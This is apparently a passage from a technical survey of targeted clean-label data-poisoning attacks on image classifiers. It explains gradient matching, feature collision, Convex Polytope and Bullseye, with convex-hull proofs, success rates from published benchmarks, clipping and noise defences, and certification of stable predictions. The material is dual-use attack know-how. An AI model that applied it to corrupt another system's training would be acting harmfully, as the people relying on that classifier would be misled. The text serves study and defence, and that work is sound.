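Separate studies provide evidence that targeted attacks can work under SGD with momentum and under Adam. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, gradient matching worked on victims trained using SGD with momentum, weight decay and augmentation. Jian and Yang's poisons changed the preferences of models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The two attacks differ in their data, models and aims, so comparing their success rates can't show which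 optimiser is more vulnerable.

No one seems to have published a comparison of victim models trained with both optimisers on the same gradient-matched poisons. A useful test would tune the learning rate for each optimiser, keep the augmentation the same, and record the adversarial gradient's inner products with the training gradient and with the actual update. If the inner product with the training gradient stayed positive while the one with the update turned negative, the test would reproduce the effect in the three-parameter example above in a real network.

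### Clipping and noise

A victim can also change the update rule on purpose, to limit what any sample can do. The best-known method is *differentially private SGD*, or DP-SGD, which people developed to stop a trained model from revealing its training data. It shortens every sample's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)\, g_i + \nu C\,\xi\right).$$

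Here $g_i$ is the gradient of sample $i$, $\nu$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed using DP-SGD against poisoning, arguing that poisons tend to produce unusually long gradients that point in unusual directions.

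Clipping affects the mixture condition directly by limiting the length of each example's gradient. In the marginal example, where the poisons' gradients have length 10, a limit of $C = 1$ cuts each poison's contribution from 5 to 0.5. If the clean gradients are shorter than the limit, poisons must then make up about 9% of the mixture instead of 1%. Even perfectly aligned poisons would need to make up almost 5%.

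Clipping each sample's gradient separately matters because clipping only the gradient of the whole batch, as many training routines do, shortens the step without changing its direction. A batch that favours the attacker therefore still does so. Even per-sample clipping has no effect on gradients already shorter than $C$, as those of clean-label poisons may be. To constrain such poisons, the victim may need to set $C$ so low that many clean gradients are shortened too.

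Clipping each sample's gradient reduces the model's accuracy. Suppose two clean samples have gradients of 10 and −1 in a model with one parameter. Their average is 4.5, and a step would lower the training loss. With $C = 1$, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model stops learning from the pair. Unusual but correctly labelled images tend to have large gradients, so clipping slows learning most on the images that are hardest to learn.

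The noise reduces accuracy differently, by adding to the curvature penalty of both losses. It averages to zero, so to first order it neither helps nor hinders the attacker. For a network with 11 million parameters, batches of 128, $C = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, the noise in each step has a length of about 26, while the clipped average gradient cannot be longer than 1. The victim has to take smaller steps or use much larger batches to learn anything, and any change that makes the ordinary task learnable again also lets more of the poisons' signal through.

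## From a lower adversarial loss to a misclassified target

Even if the victim's training lowers the adversarial loss, the attack succeeds only if the model gives "Labrador retriever" a higher probability than every other class. The adversarial loss depends only on the probability of "Labrador retriever", not on how the model divides the rest among the other classes.

### Two thresholds for the loss

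Let the classifier have $K$ classes and give the target's adversarial label the probability $p_{\text{adv}}$, so that $L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_{\text{adv}}$.

As with an inserted target, an adversarial loss below $\log 2$ guarantees success, because $p_{\text{adv}}$ is then above one half and no other class can be as probable.

If the adversarial loss is above $\log K$, then $p_{\text{adv}}$ is below $1/K$. The other $K-1$ classes share a total probability of more than $(K-1)/K$, so at least one of them has a probability above $1/K$, and the attack fails.

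When the adversarial loss is between the two thresholds, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so the loss alone determines the prediction.

Two ten-class models show how the loss can mislead:

| Model | Labrador | Otter | Each of the other eight | Adversarial loss | Prediction |
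|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0125 | 1.20 | Otter |
| B | 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.61 | Labrador |

The attack fails on model A, which has the lower adversarial loss, and succeeds on model B. If further training moved the victim from B to A, it would lower that loss and undo the attack.

An attacker can avoid this mismatch by using a loss that compares the adversarial label's score with the highest score among the other classes. MetaPoison uses one such loss, the Carlini–Wagner loss. Geiping and colleagues tried it in gradient matching, where attack success was 77.5% with it (standard error 9 points) and 91.25% without it (standard error 6 points), so the difference could be chance. A large difference would have been surprising because, on a clean surrogate that gives "otter" a probability near 1, both losses mainly push the otter score down and the Labrador score up, so their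 gradients point in nearly the same direction.

### Stationary points and the predicted class

Even if the victim's training did converge to a stationary point of the adversarial loss, as Proposition 1 states, the zero gradient there would not be enough to determine the predicted class. For example, a two-class model's output for the target could be $\theta_1\theta_2 - 1$, where the $-1$ is a fixed constant and a positive output means "Labrador". At $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$, changing either parameter alone leaves the output at $-1$, so the adversarial gradient is zero. The model gives "Labrador" a probability of 0.27, the adversarial loss is 1.31, and the prediction is still "otter".

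This cannot happen in a network that also trains its output biases, the constants that it adds to the class scores. The derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to the adversarial label's bias is $p_{\text{adv}} - 1$, whatever the other layers do, and therefore

$$\|g_{\text{adv}}\| \ge 1 - p_{\text{adv}}.$$

Standard image classifiers, including ResNet-18, usually have trainable output biases. While a network with such biases labels the target "otter", $p_{\text{adv}}$ is below one half and the adversarial gradient has norm above one half. Once the norm falls below one half, the attack has succeeded. For these classifiers, the uncertain step in the argument is whether training gets near a stationary point at all.

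Training cannot make the adversarial gradient exactly zero, because that would take a probability of 1, which requires infinitely large differences between scores. If weight decay keeps the parameters bounded, the gradient cannot approach zero either. But a gradient of length below one half is enough for the attacker.

### Losing the true label and gaining the adversarial one

A model can misclassify a target without predicting the adversarial label. Suppose the target is an otter and the adversarial label is "Labrador". Training lowers the probability of "otter" from 0.60 to 0.30, and raises "Labrador" from 0.10 to 0.33 and "beaver" from 0.30 to 0.37. The adversarial loss has fallen from 2.30 to 1.11, but the attack has failed because the model predicts "beaver".

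Geiping and colleagues plotted one target's loss and accuracy during training, under both its adversarial label and its original label, for a clean ResNet-18 and for poisoned networks averaged over eight runs. They note that the network usually stops giving the target its original label before it starts giving it the adversarial one, and they do not count the first change alone as a success. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) apply the same rule in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

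Counting any wrong label as a success would credit the attacker with the victim model's ordinary mistakes. The ResNet-18s trained without poisoning in *Witches' Brew* mislabel about 8% of CIFAR-10's test images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the models would assign a randomly chosen adversarial label by accident less than 1% of the time.

An attacker with several targets must also decide whether the success rate per target or the total number of successes matters more. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of the training set for a single target, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. With the same share of poison and 16 targets, the success rate per target fell to 18%, but each model gave an average of 2.9 targets their adversarial labels. An attacker who needs one particular suitcase to pass the scanner would prefer to poison for that target alone, while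 one who needs only a few out of many to pass might prefer to spread the poison across all of them.

### Why success varies by target and seed

Targets start at different distances from the adversarial label, so equally strong poisons succeed more often on some targets than on others. A target's *lead* is the otter's score minus the Labrador's score in a model trained on clean data. Suppose the poisons reduce any target's lead by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between training runs. If the reduction is normally distributed and no third class scores highest, a target with a lead of 3 receives the adversarial label in about 98% of runs, one with a lead of 5 in half of them, and one with a lead of 7 in about 2%.

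Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplane photographs that a network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for random targets. If each figure comes from 50 attacks, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the evidence that low-confidence targets are easier to attack is suggestive but not strong.

Randomness in the victim's training also matters, as the MetaPoison tests with different seeds showed. Geiping and colleagues trained eight victims for each of ten cases, so the standard errors they report allow a rough comparison of the two causes.

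When victims used crops and flips that the attacker had not prepared for, the success rate was 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.3 points. That implies a standard deviation between cases of about 39 points. If every victim had had the same 32.5% chance, the standard deviation between groups of eight victims would have been only about 17 points, so most of the variation came from differences between the cases. In a test where gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the standard deviation was about 12 points, close to the 11 that chance alone would produce. Differences between targets may therefore be most visible when an attack is only just strong enough.

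Results on a few hand-picked targets are hard to generalise. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the original tests of feature collision mostly involved getting airplanes misclassified as frogs, while those of Convex Polytope only involved getting frogs misclassified as ships. When they drew the classes at random, success rates changed dramatically.

### An argument that needs no gradient path

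Feature collision and Convex Polytope rest on a different argument, which concerns only the finished classifier. It applies most directly to *transfer learning*, in which the victim freezes all but the last layer of a pretrained network and trains that layer on new data. The frozen layers turn an image $x$ into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes a score $w_c^\top\phi(x) + b_c$ for each class $c$.

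Suppose that the target's features are a weighted average of the features of $k$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\phi(x^t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\phi(x_j), \qquad a_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j = 1.$$

The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the poisons' features. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. The claim is that every linear classifier that assigns the adversarial label to all the poisons also assigns it to the target.

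To prove it, take any other class $c$ and let $s_c(x)$ be the adversarial label's score for $x$ minus the score of $c$. If the classifier gives every poison the adversarial label, then $s_c(x_j) > 0$ for all $j$. Since $s_c$ is a linear function of the features plus a constant, and the weights add up to 1,

$$s_c(x^t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, s_c(x_j) > 0.$$

This holds for every other class, so the adversarial label has the highest score on the target. If two poisons have score differences of 0.4 and 1.0 and the target lies halfway between the poisons, the target's score difference is 0.7.

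Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also prove the converse. If the target's features lie outside the convex hull of the poisons' features, some linear classifier gives all the poisons the adversarial label but not the target. A flat boundary halfway between the target and the nearest point in the hull, perpendicular to the line joining them, separates the target from the whole hull.

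The optimiser, learning rate and data order do not matter here, as long as the finished classifier labels the poisons as the attacker intends. The victim has good reason to train it to do so, because the poisons' labels look correct.

The same geometry gives a direct link between the two losses. For a linear last layer, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so the adversarial loss is at most the weighted average of the poisons' losses. Those losses are terms of the training loss $L$. With equal weights $a_j = 1/k$,

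$$L_{\text{adv}} \le \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell(x_j, y^{\text{adv}}) \le \frac{N}{k}\,L.$$

For an attacker who can insert the mislabelled target itself, the corresponding bound was $N \cdot L$. With 5 poisons among 500 training images, a training loss below $5\log 2/500$, or about 0.007, would guarantee that the target is misclassified.

### Feature collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye

*Feature collision* uses the smallest possible hull, a single point. The attacker searches for an image that looks like a photograph from the adversarial class but has nearly the same features as the target. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a pretrained network whose last layer they retrained to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images per class. They ran 1,099 attacks, each with a different test image as the target and a single poison. All of them succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6%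 in the wrong class, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the frozen network exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

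If the attacker doesn't know the victim's features, a poison that matches the target in one network may lie some distance from it in another. The target still receives the adversarial label if it is closer to the poisons' hull than the nearest decision boundary is. But it isn't enough for the poisons to be the target's nearest neighbours. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the two training points closest to the target are both poisons, yet the best linear boundary still separates them from it.

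Their attack, *Convex Polytope*, is designed to surround the target with poisons instead, so that the poisons can lie further away from it. The attacker optimises a few poisons on many surrogate networks at once and lets the weights $a_j$ differ between networks. In their transfer-learning tests, with 5 poisons in a training set of 500 images, feature collision had a success rate of at most 50% on every victim architecture, while Convex Polytope's was close to or above 50% on most of them.

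Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that once the target is just inside the hull, moving it further in does not lower Convex Polytope's loss. For example, suppose two poisons have the feature values 0 and 2, and the target has the value 0.1. If the victim's features shift the target by −0.3 relative to the poisons, it leaves the hull, whereas a target at the centre, with the value 1, would stay inside. Bullseye fixes all the weights at $1/k$, which pulls the target towards the centre and makes the optimisation much faster. Aghakhani and colleagues report average improvements in attack success of 7.44% with frozen features and 26.75% when the victim fine-tunes all layers of a pretrained network.

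### When the victim retrains the features

The convex-hull proof requires the target to lie in the poisons' hull under the victim's final features. If the victim trains every layer, the poisons may no longer surround the target. Suppose two poisons have the features $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ and the target has $(1, 1)$, halfway between them. The network then learns a third feature, perhaps for webbed feet, that is 1 for the target otter and 0 for both poisons. The target's features become $(1, 1, 1)$, which no weighted average of $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$ can match. A large weight on the new feature lets the classifier label the target correctly again.

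Shafahi and colleagues observed this kind of separation when they fine-tuned a small network on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, a single poison overlapped with the target in feature space. Fine-tuning moved the poison back among the images of its own class and left the target where it was. The decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved.

They overcame this by blending a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different poisons. Training then moved the target's features, along with those of the poisons, towards the adversarial class, and about 60% of attacks succeeded when the attacker wanted a bird labelled "dog". The boundary still barely moved, but because the target's features changed, the fixed-feature argument no longer describes how the attack worked. The blend also changes pixels far more than the limits in *Witches' Brew* allow.

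Zhu and colleagues found that when the poisons surrounded the target only in the last layer's features, Convex Polytope almost never succeeded against a victim that fine-tuned all layers. When they applied the same objective to several layers at once, more than 60% of attacks succeeded on each victim architecture that was also used as a surrogate. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which differs more from the surrogates.

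Gradient matching addresses all layers from the start. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is

$$(p - e_{\text{adv}})\,\phi(x)^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_{\text{adv}}$ has a 1 at the adversarial label and 0 elsewhere. A poison with exactly the target's features therefore has the same last-layer gradient as the mislabelled target. Feature collision amounts to gradient matching for the last layer, without any control over the gradients that change the features.

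Geiping and colleagues compared the objectives on victims trained from scratch, using the same optimisation framework and a poison share of 1%:

| Victim | Pixel limit | Gradient matching | Bullseye | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 32 | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 90.00% | 3.75% | 1.25% |

On the six-layer network, Bullseye's success rate was within 8 points of gradient matching's, a gap smaller than the standard error of either result. On ResNet-18, Bullseye almost always failed. The pixel limit was also half as large for ResNet-18, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the smaller limit. A limit of 16 is still enough to poison a ResNet-18, since gradient matching succeeded there in 90% of trials.

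Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same pixel limit of 8 throughout their benchmark. Bullseye succeeded 85% of the time when the features were frozen and the attacker knew them. Against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 2.33% of the time, and gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time. But Bullseye's success rate also fell to 8.5% when the features were frozen and the attacker did not know them. The convex-hull argument can therefore fail even without retraining, because the attacker surrounds the target in the wrong feature space.

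The benchmark includes one contrary result. When the victim trained a VGG16 network from scratch on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, Bullseye succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. With 25 trials each, the difference between the two attacks could be due to chance, but a 44% success rate is far too high to dismiss as chance. Aghakhani and colleagues call the result interesting because they had not designed Bullseye for training from scratch.

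The share of poisons in the adversarial class may have contributed. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the 250 poisons made up half of the class. In the CIFAR-10 test, poisons made up a tenth. When half the images in a class are poisons, it may be harder for the network to learn features that separate them from the target. But Feature collision and Convex Polytope had the same advantage and succeeded in only 4% and 0% of trials.

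### Proving that a prediction cannot change

A failed attack does not prove that the target is safe, because another set of poisons might have worked. Certification aims to prove that no permitted set would work. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) do this by following a set of parameter vectors through training instead of a single vector. After each step, the set must contain every vector that training on any permitted version of the data could have produced.

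At the end of training, they compute upper and lower bounds on each class score for the target over the whole final set. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bounds for all other classes, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction. They call the prediction *certified stable*, and *certified correct* if it is also right. A certificate rules out every change of label, which is more than a defence against one adversarial label requires.

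The method is sound but incomplete. A certificate is always valid under its assumptions, but a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists, because the set may include parameter vectors that no poisoning could produce. The simplest version keeps a separate interval for each parameter. Take the one-parameter training loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ with a step size of 0.5, a start at 0, and a training sample $x$ that the attacker can place anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The attacker fixes $x$ before training, so the true range of $\theta$ never becomes wider than 0.2. Interval arithmetic calculates the update $\theta - 0.5(\theta - x)$ as if the two occurrences of $\theta$ could take different values:

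| Step | Width of the true range | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 11.3 |

Tighter methods keep track of such dependencies but take far more computing time. Sosnin and colleagues compared the interval method with an exact one on a support vector machine with 10 parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave bounds with a total width of 339.7. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3. It expressed the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Actual label flips reached the exact bound for every parameter.

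For larger models they used only intervals:

- On household electricity data, they trained a regression network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The bounds on its error stayed informative even when the attacker could slightly alter 10,000 samples.
- On handwritten digits, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers and allowed only label flips. The certificates could beat those of randomised smoothing, an earlier method for linear models, when there were few flips. An ensemble of 3,000 separately trained models gave stronger guarantees throughout, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.
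- On retinal scans, they used a pretrained network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, and trained only the final layer. When the attacker could alter about 500 of the 6,000 images in each batch by more than 0.02 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the network before fine-tuning.
- For predicting a car's steering angle, they fine-tuned only the fully connected layers, with 100, 50 and 10 units, and bounded the effect of altered labels.

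Intervals work least well for the models that targeted attacks usually involve. Sosnin and colleagues report that the bounds loosen as networks become wider or deeper, that guarantees are weaker for multi-class cross-entropy than for regression or two-class problems, and that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs. They do not certify a network as large as ResNet-18 in any of their experiments.

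The certificates also assume fixed starting parameters, a fixed data order and fixed training settings. The attacker's uncertainty about the seed does not matter, because victims know their own seed and can certify their own run. A certificate for one run does not cover a model retrained with another seed.

Victims can use the method even if their data is already poisoned. If the attacker changed at most $n$ images by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the clean dataset is within the same distance of the poisoned one. If the prediction on the target is stable, the same run would therefore have produced it on the clean data.
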